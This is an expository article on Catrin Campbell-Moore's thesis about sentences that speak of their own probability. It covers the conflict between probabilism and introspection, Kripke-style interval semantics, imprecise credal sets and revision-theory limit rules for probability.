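# Catrin Campbell-Moore's "Self-Referential Probability": sentences about their own probability and the norms of rational belief

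## Sentences about their own probability, and the clash with introspection

Self-referential probability is a topic in philosophical logic and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. It concerns sentences that are about their own probability. The standard example goes by the name π:

> π: The probability of π is not at least 1/2.

π is a close relative of the liar, a sentence λ equivalent to "λ is not true", and much of the work on π borrows from the large literature on that older paradox. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, the doctoral thesis that she defended at LMU Munich in January 2016 under Hannes Leitgeb's supervision, asks two questions about languages that contain π. One is what semantics they can have, that is, how to settle which of their sentences are true. The other is what norms of rationality apply to someone with beliefs about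 such sentences.

Probability here mostly means credence, an agent's degree of belief in a sentence, normally a number from 0 to 1. Probabilism is the norm that credences must obey the probability axioms. For sentences, the axioms are that every logical truth has credence 1, that no credence is negative, and that if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B. One can picture an agent who obeys them as spreading one unit of weight over the ways things might be and giving each sentence the total weight of the ways that make it true. It follows that her credence in "not A" is 1 minus her credence in A and that, if she is certain of arithmetic, she gives the same credence to any two sentences that arithmetic proves equivalent.

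Ordinary situations can have the same shape as π. Adapting a case from Hilary Greaves, Campbell-Moore describes Alice, who is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she comes across as lacking in confidence, and Alice is useless at play-acting, so she comes across that way exactly if she really does lack it. More precisely, Alice gets the promotion exactly if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. Suppose Alice knows all this. If she is fairly confident, she can work out that the promotion won't come, and her confidence looks silly. If she isn't, she can work out that it will come, and then her doubt looks silly too. (With the condition the other way round there is no such trouble. If a yoga teacher tells you, reliably, that you will manage a handstand exactly if your credence that you will is at least 1/2, then full confidence and full doubt each prove themselves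 right.)

Self-reference can arise by accident. In an example from Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), a candidate called Smith says that he doesn't have high credence in anything the country's next Prime Minister says today. Smith doesn't know that he is going to win, so his remark applies to itself. Nobody could detect this from the wording alone, a point the logician Saul Kripke had already made about ordinary talk of truth.

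### Why the language contains such sentences

A tempting reaction is to choose a formal language in which nobody can write π down. Two familiar designs do this.

One is a hierarchy of languages. The bottom language has no notion of probability, the next has one for sentences of the bottom language, the one above that has one for sentences of both, and so on. No sentence can therefore be about its own probability. This adapts Alfred Tarski's treatment of truth, and Campbell-Moore repeats the old objection to such hierarchies, that people apply a single notion of chance to everything rather than a different one at each level.

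The other design treats probability as an operator, which attaches to a sentence to make a longer one, much as "not" does. Attaching it to "it will rain" gives "it is at least 60% likely that it will rain", and one can repeat the step. Operators therefore handle probabilities of probabilities quite well, such as a forecast that there is a 70% chance that this evening the chance of rain tomorrow will be 80%. They block self-reference because a sentence is always longer than its parts. But they cannot easily express general claims. "Chris has some non-extremal degrees of belief" means that there is *something* in which Chris's credence is above 0 and below 1. An operator attaches to a particular sentence, so it cannot apply to an unspecified "something". One could at least write out "all tautologies have probability 1" as an endless list of instances, but no such list can express "some", still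 less that another person, Artemisa, is certain that Chris has such a belief.

So Campbell-Moore formalises probability as a predicate in an ordinary first-order language that contains arithmetic. Each sentence has a number as its code, and the predicate "has probability at least 1/2" applies to these codes. "Something" now ranges over numbers, so the sentence about Chris is easy to write.

The language then contains π whether we want it or not, because of the diagonal lemma, on which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem rests. According to the lemma, for any property F that the language can express, there is a sentence that arithmetic proves equivalent to "the sentence with my code has F". To construct it, we start with the formula "the result of putting x into the blank of the formula whose code is x has property F". This formula has a blank, x, and we put the formula's own code, k, into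 it. The resulting sentence ascribes F to the result of putting k into the blank of formula k, which is that same sentence. If F is "does not have probability at least 1/2", the sentence is π.

Any language that lets us generalise over sentences and do elementary arithmetic with their codes therefore already contains π. Using the operator language doesn't permanently avoid the problems. To describe Alice in it, we would add the axiom that she gets the promotion exactly if her credence in getting it is not at least 1/2, and the same problems would return.

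### The inconsistency

Introspection is the norm that an agent should be certain of what her own credences are and are not. If her credence in A is at least r, she should be certain of "the probability of A is at least r" (the positive half). If her credence is not at least r, she should be certain of "the probability of A is not at least r" (the negative half). This ideal looks harmless, and some would call it trivial.

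H stands for "the probability of π is at least 1/2", so arithmetic proves that π is equivalent to "not H". If an agent satisfies both probabilism (with certainty about arithmetic) and introspection, what is her credence in π?

1. Say it is at least 1/2. By positive introspection her credence in H is 1. Then her credence in "not H" is 0. But π is equivalent to "not H", so her credence in π is 0, which is not at least 1/2.
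2. Say it is below 1/2. By negative introspection her credence in "not H" is 1. So her credence in π is 1, which is not below 1/2.

A credence of exactly 1/2 falls under the first case, so there is no credence she can have. The argument uses only two requirements of probabilism, that provably equivalent sentences get equal credence and that the negation of anything certain gets credence 0. It therefore still applies to someone who often violates the addition rule but meets these two requirements.

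Positive introspection can lead to a contradiction even without negative introspection. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves this using a variant of π, a sentence σ equivalent to "σ does not have probability 1", and a deliberately minimal theory of a probability predicate. Suppose σ has probability 1. By positive introspection, "σ has probability 1" also has probability 1. That sentence implies "not σ", so "not σ" has probability 1 too, which is impossible. Hence σ does not have probability 1. This conclusion is equivalent to σ, so σ has been proved, and in this theory whatever is provable has probability 1, which gives a contradiction. Because the last step applies that rule to a sentence derived from introspection, the result concerns an agent who is certain that she introspects. It leaves room for models in which positive introspection merely happens to hold.

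### What could give way

Michael Caie took the clash as a prima facie case against probabilism. Most epistemologists would probably suspect introspection first, which some philosophers oppose for reasons unrelated to π. In *Epistemic Self-Respect*, Christensen (2007) argues that even an ideally rational agent need not be certain of her own credences. Agents clearly can be wrong about their degrees of belief, so she would need some reason to think she is an exception, and no evidence of her own perfection could be good enough to justify *absolute* certainty. He also reports an argument in the style of Timothy Williamson that a credence of 0.2 feels no different from one of 0.2000000001, so someone with the second couldn't be sure that she doesn't have the first. Christensen finds this argument compelling in his own case but hesitates to apply it to ideal agents.

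Such doubts make it reasonable to be slightly unsure of one's own credences. But π requires a coherent agent to give credence of at most 1/2 to whichever of π and H is true. Her credences in the two must sum to 1, so if she has credence 0.3 in π, she has 0.7 in H, although H is false of her. If she has credence 0.8 in π, she has 0.2 in H, although H is true. This is a bad failure of self-knowledge for an agent with credence 0.3 in π, but for one with credence 0.4999 it is roughly what the Williamson-style argument would lead us to expect, and later proposals for approximate introspection use this fact.

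Dropping introspection also fails to save some weaker principles. One is self-trust, which says that an agent's credence in A should be at least 1/2 conditional on her own credence in A being at least 1/2, and below 1/2 conditional on its not being at least 1/2. Now let A be π. Conditional on her credence in π not being at least 1/2, her credence in π is 1, because π is equivalent to that condition, but self-trust requires it to be below 1/2. (If her credence in π is 0, that conditional credence may be undefined, but then her credence in π conditional on its being at least 1/2 is 0, and self-trust requires at least 1/2.) Campbell-Moore proves the result for deference in general, so it also applies to David Lewis's Principal Principle, on which credences should follow objective chances. Christensen had his own counterexample to self-trust, in which psychologists tell him that he probably has,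 like most people from his culture, a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. Conditional on their being right, his credence that he is the Messiah should still be less than one in a million. Unlike the counterexample from π, which depends on arithmetic, his depends on peculiar evidence about oneself.

Another response is to deny that a rational agent would believe the equivalence that causes the problem. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish unreliable faculties, which track the truth poorly, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to give wrong answers. In the simplest case, an anti-expert about a claim either believes it when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. Roy Sorensen had noticed that a consistent person with perfect knowledge of her own beliefs cannot believe that she is an anti-expert, and Egan and Elga extended this result to degrees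 of belief and to decent but imperfect self-knowledge. They advise staying coherent and not believing that one is an anti-expert. A geologist who discovers that her record in geology is dreadful should change her geological opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert. Likewise, Alice should not accept what she seems to have learned about her boss.

This may well be hard to accept in Alice's case, where the evidence could be as good as one likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* also raises an objection: if the geologist gives no credence to being an anti-expert *now*, what reason does she have to change her mind about geology?

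Whoever is right about that, the advice doesn't help with π. Alice's equivalence is a contingent claim about a boss, which she might doubt or never have heard of (in which case she has no problem), whereas the equivalence of π with "not H" is a theorem of arithmetic. To avoid it, an agent would have to be less than certain of some elementary mathematics; Campbell-Moore notes that Robinson arithmetic, a weak system without the principle of induction, is enough to prove it. The agent doesn't need to believe the equivalence for the contradiction to arise, only to give both sides the same credence. Campbell-Moore suggests that if a theory of rational belief has to cope with π anyway, it may as well treat Alice the same way and allow her to learn the truth about her situation.

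Campbell-Moore keeps the idea behind introspection but blames its wording, which she repairs with a truth predicate. This has some appeal even if one agrees with Christensen that rationality doesn't require introspection, because it would be odd if a bit of coding showed that a coherent agent *could not* know her own degrees of belief. But whether the reworded principle works depends on when sentences containing "true" and "probable" are true, so Campbell-Moore needs a semantics for them.

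### Possible worlds, and why the usual clauses fail

The natural starting point is a probabilistic modal structure: a set of possible worlds, each with a probability measure on how likely the agent in that world takes each set of worlds to be. Campbell-Moore illustrates it with an urn of 90 balls, 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red. Someone draws a ball at random and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour, with these measures:

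| World the agent is in | Weight on yellow | Weight on blue | Weight on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If probability is treated as an operator, the semantics is straightforward. "It is at least r likely that A" is true at a world exactly if the measure there gives at least r to the set of worlds where A is true. "The ball is blue" has probability 1/2 at both the blue world and the red world, so at the blue world the agent gives probability 1 to its having probability 1/2, and thus knows her own credences. A structure is introspective if, at every world, the agent gives probability 1 to the set of worlds where she has the same measure as at that world.

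In the operator language, the clause works as a definition because it interprets longer sentences in terms of shorter ones. It can't define the predicate this way, because a predicate applied to a code is always a short, atomic sentence, however complicated the coded sentence is. For the predicate, the clause becomes an equation that may have no solution: each world must assign probabilities to all sentences so that each sentence's probability at a world equals the weight of the worlds where the sentence is true *given those same assignments*.

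The urn structure has no solution. The blue and red worlds have the same measure, so π has the same probability at both, and therefore the same truth value at both. If π is true, the agent there gives it probability 1, which makes it false. If π is false, she gives it probability 0, which makes it true. The same contradiction arises at the yellow world alone, and in the omniscient structure, which consists of a single world to which the agent gives probability 1. In that structure "has probability 1" behaves like "is true", so π is the liar sentence. No introspective structure has a solution, since a solution would give us a coherent agent who introspects, which the theorem above rules out.

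The trouble with π can go away if the agent is wrong about herself. Suppose there are two worlds, and in each the agent is certain that she is in the other. Then π is true at one world exactly if it is false at the other, so we can make it true at the first and false at the second. This structure still fails because of another sentence, γ, which Campbell-Moore takes from work by Vann McGee in 1985 and renders informally as "I do not have fully introspected certainty of γ". Let C1 be "I am certain of γ", C2 "I am certain of C1", C3 "I am certain of C2", and so on. Then γ is provably equivalent in arithmetic to "not all of C1, C2, C3, ... are true".

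Suppose that γ is false at some world. Then C1, C2, C3, ... are all true there. Since C2 and all the later sentences are true, the agent is certain of C1, of C2, and so on. If her measure is countably additive, meaning that it obeys the addition rule for infinite sequences of incompatible cases as well as for pairs, then she is also certain that all of them are true together, and so that γ is false. But C1 is true, so she is also certain of γ, and she cannot be certain of both. Hence γ is true at every world. But then the agent is certain of γ at every world, so C1 is true everywhere. It follows that C2 is true everywhere, then C3, and so on. Since all of them are true, γ is false, which contradicts the conclusion that it is true.

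So no structure with countably additive measures has a solution, provided that "number" means the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... at each world. This includes every finite structure, because measures on finitely many worlds are always countably additive. The argument does not apply to infinite structures whose measures are only finitely additive. In such a structure, an agent could be certain of each number that it is not the winning ticket, and also certain that some number is, so certainty about each number does not imply certainty about all of them together. Campbell-Moore leaves open whether any such structure has a solution.

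One could call structures without a solution defective and ban them. For introspective structures, that would amount to giving up introspection. But the ban would also have to cover every finite structure, whether or not its agents are introspective, including the urn, a coin toss and nearly every other standard example. Campbell-Moore finds this too restrictive, which seems right, since nothing is wrong with the urn example. She keeps the structures and changes how they interpret the probability predicate, using methods that logicians first developed for the liar paradox.

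## Kripke-style semantics: probabilities as intervals and as sets

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth starts from how someone might work out what is true in a language with its own truth predicate. She can settle "0 = 0" by arithmetic alone. Having done that, she can settle "'0 = 0' is true", then the claim that *that* is true, and so on. She never gets to the liar, because to settle λ she would first have to settle λ. Kripke leaves such sentences undecided, and Campbell-Moore extends his method to probability. (Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, had already built a similar semantics, which turns out to be a special case of hers.)

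### Evaluating in stages

At each stage, every world in a probabilistic modal structure has a list of the sentences that count as true there so far and a list of those that count as false. Both lists start empty. The next stage follows these rules:

- The facts at the world settle any sentence that doesn't mention truth or probability.
- "A is true" gets whatever verdict A already has.
- "A or B" is true once either part is true, false once both are false, and otherwise undecided. (This is the strong Kleene scheme, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. It treats "some number is F" as an endless "or".)
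- "The probability of A is at least r" is true once the worlds where A already counts as true have a total weight of at least r. It is false once the worlds where A already counts as false weigh more than 1 − r, since the remaining worlds then weigh less than r.

Suppose an agent gives weight 1/3 to each of three worlds, and that so far A is true in one, false in another and undecided in the last. Then "the probability of A is at least 0.3" is true, because 1/3 is more than 0.3. "At least 0.7" is false, because even if A turns out true in the undecided world, its probability will only be 2/3. "At least 0.5" stays undecided, because the probability could end up as 1/3 or 2/3. So A has the probability interval [1/3, 2/3]. The lower end is the total weight of the worlds where A is true, and the upper end is the total weight of the worlds where it isn't false.

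The rules use only existing verdicts, never the lack of one. "At least 0.7" came out false because of the weight of the worlds where A is false, not because too few worlds had made A true. Adding verdicts to the input therefore never removes any from the output, and no later stage overturns an earlier one. After all the finite stages, we pool their verdicts and carry on. Since there are only so many pairs of a world and a sentence, the lists must eventually stop growing, which gives us a fixed point. If we start from empty lists, we reach the least fixed point, whose verdicts every other fixed point shares. The same reasoning works for other notions too: *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) uses it to apply Kripke's method at every world of a model of belief.

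The semantics gives ordinary sentences the expected verdicts. In the urn example, the first stage determines whether "the ball is blue" is true, the second gives that sentence probability 1/2, and the third makes the agent certain of that probability. Every sentence that the operator language can express gets a verdict after finitely many stages, the same one that the operator semantics gives. Some sentences that the operator language cannot express also get the expected verdict. For example, "0 = 0 or λ" is true everywhere, so it has probability 1.

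At the least fixed point, λ and π both get [0, 1]. The worlds where π is true have total weight 0 at the start, as do the worlds where it is false. Neither weight is large enough to settle whether the probability of π is at least 1/2, so π stays undecided and the next stage starts with the same weights. If a coin is fair, "Heads or λ" gets the intermediate interval [0.5, 1], because it is true at the heads world and undecided at the tails world.

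The drawback is that "λ or not λ" is also undecided, and so gets [0, 1] rather than 1. So does the contradiction "λ and not λ". Campbell-Moore replies that this adapts probabilism to a non-classical logic rather than abandoning it, because the lower ends of the intervals obey the probability axioms appropriate to strong Kleene logic, and the upper ends obey those of a companion logic. That will reassure only those who are willing to give up classical logic for these sentences. If the measures in the structure are countably additive, both ends of the intervals still satisfy N-additivity, the condition that the probability of "some number is F" is the limit of the probabilities of "0 is F or ... or n is F". Several rival theories cannot satisfy this condition.

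### Introspection with a truth predicate

Campbell-Moore turns a fixed point into a classical model by "closing it off", so that norms can be stated in ordinary logic. In the closed-off model, a claim that a sentence is true, or has probability at least r, holds if that claim is true at the fixed point and is false otherwise. So it is false that π has probability at least 1/2. It is also false that π has probability less than 1/2, because the interval [0, 1] doesn't lie below 1/2, so "not at least 1/2" doesn't imply "less than 1/2" in this model.

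Negative introspection, as the previous section stated it, now fails for π. The probability of π is not at least 1/2, but the agent isn't certain of this, since that claim gets [0, 1] as well. The restated principles are:

- If it is *true* that the probability of A is at least r, the agent is certain that it is at least r.
- If it is *true* that the probability of A is not at least r, the agent is certain that it is not at least r.

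Here "true" is the truth predicate of the formal language. For π neither condition is met, so the principles demand nothing.

The strategy comes from Johannes Stern's work on necessity. On one popular view, the purpose of the truth predicate is to let us move between a sentence and a claim about its name. Principles about necessity or probability should therefore use the truth predicate for that step. Another result in the thesis fits well with this. If we treat probability as an operator but keep a truth predicate, and translate "the probability of A" as "the probability that A is true", every sentence gets the same verdict at the least fixed point as before, so all the self-reference can be expressed using the truth predicate.

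In the closed-off models, the rewording leaves the positive half unchanged, because "it is true that the probability of A is at least r" is equivalent to the same claim without "it is true that". (The proof in *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* that positive introspection leads to contradiction doesn't apply, because it assumes that everything provable has probability 1, and "λ or not λ" doesn't.) The rewording does change the negative half, because "it is true that the probability of A is not at least r" is equivalent to "the probability of A is less than r". So the agent must be certain of this when her whole interval lies below r, but need not be when it straddles r.

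Campbell-Moore defends this wording with a theorem about frames. A frame consists of the worlds and measures of a structure, without the ordinary facts at each world. The restated principles hold at every fixed point, however we fill in those facts, if and only if the frame is weakly introspective, meaning that whenever an agent's weight on a set of worlds lies between two bounds, she is certain that it does. Campbell-Moore calls this match a very strong argument for her formulation. That seems too generous, because her proof that the principles force weak introspection needs only an ordinary sentence, such as "the coin lands heads", so the old principles, restricted to ordinary sentences, would pick out the same frames. The theorem does show that the new wording loses nothing for ordinary sentences and can safely cover all the others. For π, the new wording gives a weaker norm than the original.

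The closed-off models are also odd in that they satisfy "the probability of π is not at least 1/2", and therefore π, even though "π is true" is false in them and the agent isn't certain of π. A later talk, *An Order-Theoretic Approach to Kripkean Theories of Probability and Truth*, avoids closing off. It also extends the construction to fixed points other than the least and to schemes other than strong Kleene, but leaves several philosophical questions about these open. Without closing off, however, an "if ... then" sentence whose parts are both undecided is itself undecided, so the restated principle is no longer true of π. Kripke's theory is known to have difficulty with conditionals. Stern (2024), in *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, shows how to add a logically adequate one for truth.

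Campbell-Moore gives an axiom system, ProbKF, for reasoning about the closed-off models. It combines arithmetic with KF, a standard set of axioms for Kripke's notion of truth, and adds axioms linking truth to probability, such as the equivalences used above. ProbKF replaces the usual addition rule with one that doesn't mention negation: the probabilities of A and B have the same sum as the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B". Under another rule, B is at least as probable as A if the truth of A provably implies the truth of B. Everything provable in ProbKF holds in all the closed-off models. If we add the ω-rule, everything that holds in all of them is also provable. This rule allows one to infer "every number is F" from the infinitely many premises "0 is F", "1 is F", and so on. Nobody could write out such a proof, but the rule excludes non-standard numbers, which ordinary axioms can't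 do. Adding the restated introspection principles yields a system that is complete in the same sense for weakly introspective structures.

### Sets of probability functions

Supervaluational logic keeps "λ or not λ" by considering many classical interpretations at once and counting a sentence as true if it is true on all of them. "λ or not λ" is then true, although neither λ nor not λ is. *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025) describes the drawback that truth no longer distributes over "or".

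Applied to probability, this leads to a familiar model of belief in which an agent's credal state is a *set* of probability functions, like a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The model belongs to a family called imprecise probabilities, which have uses from statistics to behavioural economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*.

Let p be an assignment that gives every sentence a probability at every world. We get a new assignment, Θ(p), by using p to interpret the probability predicate, finding which sentences are true at which worlds, and giving each sentence the weight of the worlds where it is true. The previous section showed that in many structures no p satisfies Θ(p) = p. We can instead take a set of assignments, apply Θ to every member, and collect the results. The set is a stable state if the results form the same set.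 Each member is then Θ(q) for some member q, which may be a different one.

In the omniscient structure, if p assigns π a probability below 1/2, then π is true and Θ(p) assigns it 1. If p assigns it a probability of 1/2 or more, then π is false and Θ(p) assigns it 0. Applying Θ therefore changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so the stable set of values for π is {0, 1}.

A basketball example adapted from Michael Caie combines this with ordinary uncertainty. An agent gives weight 0.9 to a world where she makes her free throw exactly if her credence that she will make it is below 1/2, and weight 0.1 to a world where she makes it whatever her credence. If her credence is below 1/2, she makes the shot in both worlds, and the next value is 1. If it is 1/2 or more, she makes it only in the second world, and the next value is 0.1. The stable set is {0.1, 1}.

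The whole set has to count as the agent's opinion. It can't be merely unclear which member is her real credence, since every member looks wrong by its own standards. For the same reason, Campbell-Moore resists filling in the values between 0 and 1, though supporters of imprecise probability often do this with such sets. No member would ever endorse a credence of 0.4 in π, for example.

This gives Campbell-Moore an unusual argument for imprecise credences, which is that in these cases every precise credence undermines itself, while a set of credences need not. The usual arguments are that exact numbers are psychologically unrealistic or that vague evidence calls for vague opinions. Her 2018 talk *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios* turned her argument into general advice for anyone who would want to change her mind whatever she believed. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability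 and Rationality*, reaches a similar view by a different route, arguing that one should suspend judgement about the probabilistic liar and that imprecise credences are the way to represent this.

One of Campbell-Moore's own examples shows a weakness in the approach. Ann's credences in heads are {0.1, 0.9}, and Owen knows this. The sentence "Ann's credence in heads is not at least 1/2" is true for 0.1 and false for 0.9, so the semantics gives Owen the credences {0, 1} in that sentence. He isn't missing any information about Ann, and he looks maximally torn only because the language can't describe her set as a whole.

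Jack Spencer put the corresponding objection about introspection to Campbell-Moore. If an agent's mental state is the whole set, an introspective agent should be able to recognise it, and then the old conflict returns. Suppose a sentence ρ is equivalent to "not every member of my set gives ρ at least 1/2", and the agent knows her set. If every member gives ρ at least 1/2, she knows that ρ is false, and every member should give it 0. If some member doesn't, she knows that ρ is true, and every member should give it 1. Campbell-Moore left the objection to future research. Bowen responds to this kind of "revenge" problem by arguing that the agent's attitude to such a sentence should be indeterminate, which she represents by a set of *sets* of credences. She accepts that one can then construct a new problem sentence about indeterminacy, and repeats the answer one level up. Whether this solves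 the problem or only postpones it depends on how acceptable one finds an endless regress.

### Do stable states exist?

So far we have looked at problem sentences one at a time. Campbell-Moore claims that every probabilistic modal structure has a stable state for the whole language, because Θ is monotone: a larger input set never gives a smaller output set. Monotonicity does guarantee a fixed point, but the empty set is already one, so this doesn't show that a non-empty one exists. Starting with nothing was harmless in the interval construction, because an empty list of verdicts only means that we haven't decided anything yet. But an empty set of assignments leaves us with no way of assigning probabilities. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) makes the parallel point about truth: non-trivial fixed points require a further guarantee that some admissible interpretation remains at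 every stage.

The omniscient structure has no non-empty stable state. The reason is McGee's sentence γ from the previous section, which is true exactly if C1, C2, C3, ... (certainty of γ, certainty of C1, and so on) are not all true. Suppose there were such a state, with a member p0. Then p0 must be Θ(p1) for some member p1, which must be Θ(p2) for some member p2, and so on without end (members may repeat). Say that a sentence holds at n if it is true when pₙ interprets the probability predicate. Since there is only one world, pₙ gives a sentence probability 1 if it holds at n + 1, and 0 if it doesn't.

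1. C1 therefore holds at n exactly if γ holds at n + 1. C2 holds at n exactly if C1 holds at n + 1, and so exactly if γ holds at n + 2. In general, Cₖ holds at n exactly if γ holds at n + k.
2. So γ holds at n exactly if γ fails at some number greater than n.
3. Suppose γ fails at n. Then by step 2 it holds at every greater number, including n + 1. But if it holds at n + 1, it fails at some number greater than n + 1, which is a contradiction.
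4. So γ never fails. But then it holds at 0, and by step 2 it must fail somewhere, which is again a contradiction.

This follows the pattern of Stephen Yablo's paradox, but with "some" in place of "all". In Yablo's version, each sentence in an endless sequence means that all the later ones are untrue. Like the earlier argument about γ, this one depends on "number" meaning the ordinary numbers.

The same problem arises in any structure with countably additive measures, not only the omniscient one. The previous section's reasoning carries over, except that on a member p = Θ(q), the agent is certain of whatever is true on q at worlds with a total weight of 1. If γ were false at some world on p, she would have to be certain there both that γ is true on q and that it is false on q. So γ is true at every world on every member. But then C1, C2, C3, ... are all true as well, which makes γ false.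 No finite structure, including the free-throw structure, therefore has a non-empty stable state for the whole language, so sets do no better than single functions in these structures.

A weaker version of the argument for imprecise credences still holds. It applies to a finite group of sentences in a finite structure, provided that each sentence's truth at each world depends only on ordinary facts and on the probabilities of sentences in the group. One round of evaluation can then produce only finitely many results for the group, so repeated rounds must eventually cycle, and the cycle is a stable state. This covers π, Alice's promotion and the free throw, but not γ, which depends on infinitely many other sentences. Campbell-Moore's later chapter *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021) is also more modest, offering states that don't undermine themselves for "certain situations" that philosophers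 have regarded as challenges for rationality.

One remedy for the whole language is the more usual supervaluational method, which Campbell-Moore describes in an appendix. It starts from a consistent list of verdicts, considers *every* complete and consistent way of extending it, and carries forward only what is true on all of them. The committee can't become empty, since any consistent list has such an extension. But it now contains members that no member endorses, and the method restricts which sets can be credal states, so she prefers not to use it.

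Another remedy uses a model of belief that Campbell-Moore introduced for other purposes in *Probability Filters as a Model of Belief* (2021) and developed in *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles*, partly to avoid criticisms of credal sets. An agent's state is a collection of constraints on probability functions. She must accept whatever follows from any finite number of them, but need not accept what follows only from infinitely many. Suppose she accepts that her assignment results from at least one round of evaluation, at least two, at least three, and so on. Any finite number of these constraints can be met together, and another round of evaluation gives back the same collection, so her state is stable for the whole language. But no assignment in the omniscient structure meets them all. She is certain of each of C1, C2, C3, ... and also certain that they are not all true, so she violates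 N-additivity, which the intervals preserved.

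## Revision sequences and other ways to keep single-valued probabilities

Intervals, sets and collections of constraints don't give the agent a single number for π. The revision theory of truth, which Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed independently, suggests a way to give her one while keeping classical logic, but the evaluation never settles.

The revision theory starts with a guess about which sentences are true. Any starting guess is allowed, for example that no sentence is true. Given the guess, every sentence, including those that contain the word "true", is either true or false in the ordinary classical way, and the sentences that come out true form the next guess. From that guess, "0 = 0" is added at the first revision and "'0 = 0' is true" at the second, and both stay in. The sentence λ is "λ is not true". If λ is not in the guess at some stage, then "λ is not true" holds at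 that stage, so λ is in the next guess. It is then left out of the one after that, and the theory counts λ as paradoxical because this alternation never ends.

### Probability as a share of stages

Hannes Leitgeb, Campbell-Moore's supervisor, added probability to this picture in papers of 2008 and 2012. His rule is that a sentence's probability at a stage is the share of the earlier stages at which it held. In the following table we start with an empty list of truths and give every sentence probability 0:

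| Stage | Probability of λ | Probability of π | Probability of "it is true that 0 = 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

λ holds at every other stage, so its share tends to 1/2. For π, the share itself decides what happens next. At stage 0 its probability is below 1/2, so π holds, and its share at stage 1 is 1. That makes π false at stage 1. It is false at stage 2 as well, because 1/2 is at least 1/2, and the share drops to 1/3. Then π holds again. Whenever the share is below 1/2 it goes up, whenever it is 1/2 or more it goes down, and the steps get smaller and smaller, so it also tends to 1/2.

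Leitgeb wanted to satisfy a principle he calls Probabilistic Convention T, on which the probability of A equals the probability that A is true. Tarski had shown that no classical interpretation makes A and "A is true" equivalent for every sentence A. The two can still have equal probability, because "A is true" holds at a stage exactly if A held at the stage before. After n stages, the shares of stages at which they hold therefore differ by at most 1/n, and this difference vanishes in the limit. The principle also determines the probability of λ without any counting of stages. Since λ is equivalent to "λ is not true", its probability is 1 minus the probability that λ is true. By the principle, that is 1 minus the probability of λ itself, so the probability of λ is 1/2.

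### Going past the finite stages

Why not stop there? Consider the sentence "however many times you write 'it is true that' in front of '0 = 0', the result is true". This is obviously right. But at each finite stage the list contains only finitely many of these results, so the sentence is false at every finite stage and its share is always 0. To get it right we need a stage ω that comes after all the finite ones, then stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then another limit stage after those. (Campbell-Moore restarts the count of stages after each limit, so that she only ever takes shares of finitely many.)

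Gupta's idea was that a limit stage should sum up whatever the earlier stages have brought about. The usual version applies this only to verdicts on sentences. If a sentence is counted as true at every stage from some point up to the limit, it is also counted as true at the limit. This is too weak for probabilities, which often approach a number without reaching it.

However, not *every* property that has settled down can be carried over. The probability of "it is true that 0 = 0" is below 1 at every finite stage, but it eventually stays above 0.9, later above 0.99, and so on. No real number is below 1 and above all of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, .... Campbell-Moore therefore carries over only closed properties. A property is closed if, whenever a sequence of interpretations with that property converges, the limit has it too. "At most 1" is closed, but "below 1" is not. Once we drop "below 1", the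 other conditions leave 1 as the only possible value at the limit. By the same reasoning, λ and π both get 1/2 at stage ω.

Some closed properties relate different sentences, such as "the probability of A is 1 minus the probability of B". Obeying the probability axioms is also closed, as is having exactly one of A and "not A" on the list of truths. The probabilities at a limit are therefore coherent without any extra stipulation. Under this rule, two differently worded liar sentences that have always agreed still agree at the limit. The permissive rule that Gupta and Nuel Belnap adopted in their 1993 book instead lets us treat each unsettled sentence as we please.

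There is always an interpretation that has all the required properties, because any finite number of them hold together at some earlier stage, which is enough for closed properties, though not for properties in general. The restriction to closed properties prevents the problem from the previous section, where the agent with an endless list of constraints could meet any finite number of them but not all of them together.

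The probability of π keeps changing after the limit, though, and no stage is the final one. At stage ω the probability of π is 1/2, so π is false there. The count restarts, and the next probabilities of π are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and so on, as before. For this reason Campbell-Moore disregards lapses that last only finitely many stages after a limit. Otherwise "close to 1/2" would never count as settled at later limits.

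The earlier stages do not always determine the limit either. Take a sentence δ that is true if its probability is below 0.4, false if it is above 0.6, and otherwise true exactly if it was true at the previous stage. Its share forever alternates between rising above 0.6 and falling below 0.4. The closed properties only require its limit to lie from 0.4 to 0.6, and any value in that range is admissible. Campbell-Moore proves that there are infinitely many choices at every limit stage. Her existence proof relies on the axiom of choice and does not show how to make these choices, so she suggests reading the definition as a test of whether a given sequence is a revision sequence, rather than as instructions for building one.

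Campbell-Moore also published the rule about closed properties in *Limits in the Revision Theory*. In the same issue of the journal, *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb 2018) proposes an alternative that avoids some of the rule's undesirable features. The paper applies it to a language with a truth predicate but no probability predicate, so the results cover λ but not yet π. For every finite sample of stages, taken from anywhere in a long revision sequence, they calculate the share of stages at which a sentence held. The sentence has probability r if, for any margin of error, *enough* samples give a share within that margin of r. An ultrafilter defines "enough". It is a collection of sets of samples, and the sets in it are those that count as enough. For any set of samples, either the set or its complement counts as enough, but not both. If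 two sets count as enough, so does their overlap, and so does any set that contains either of them.

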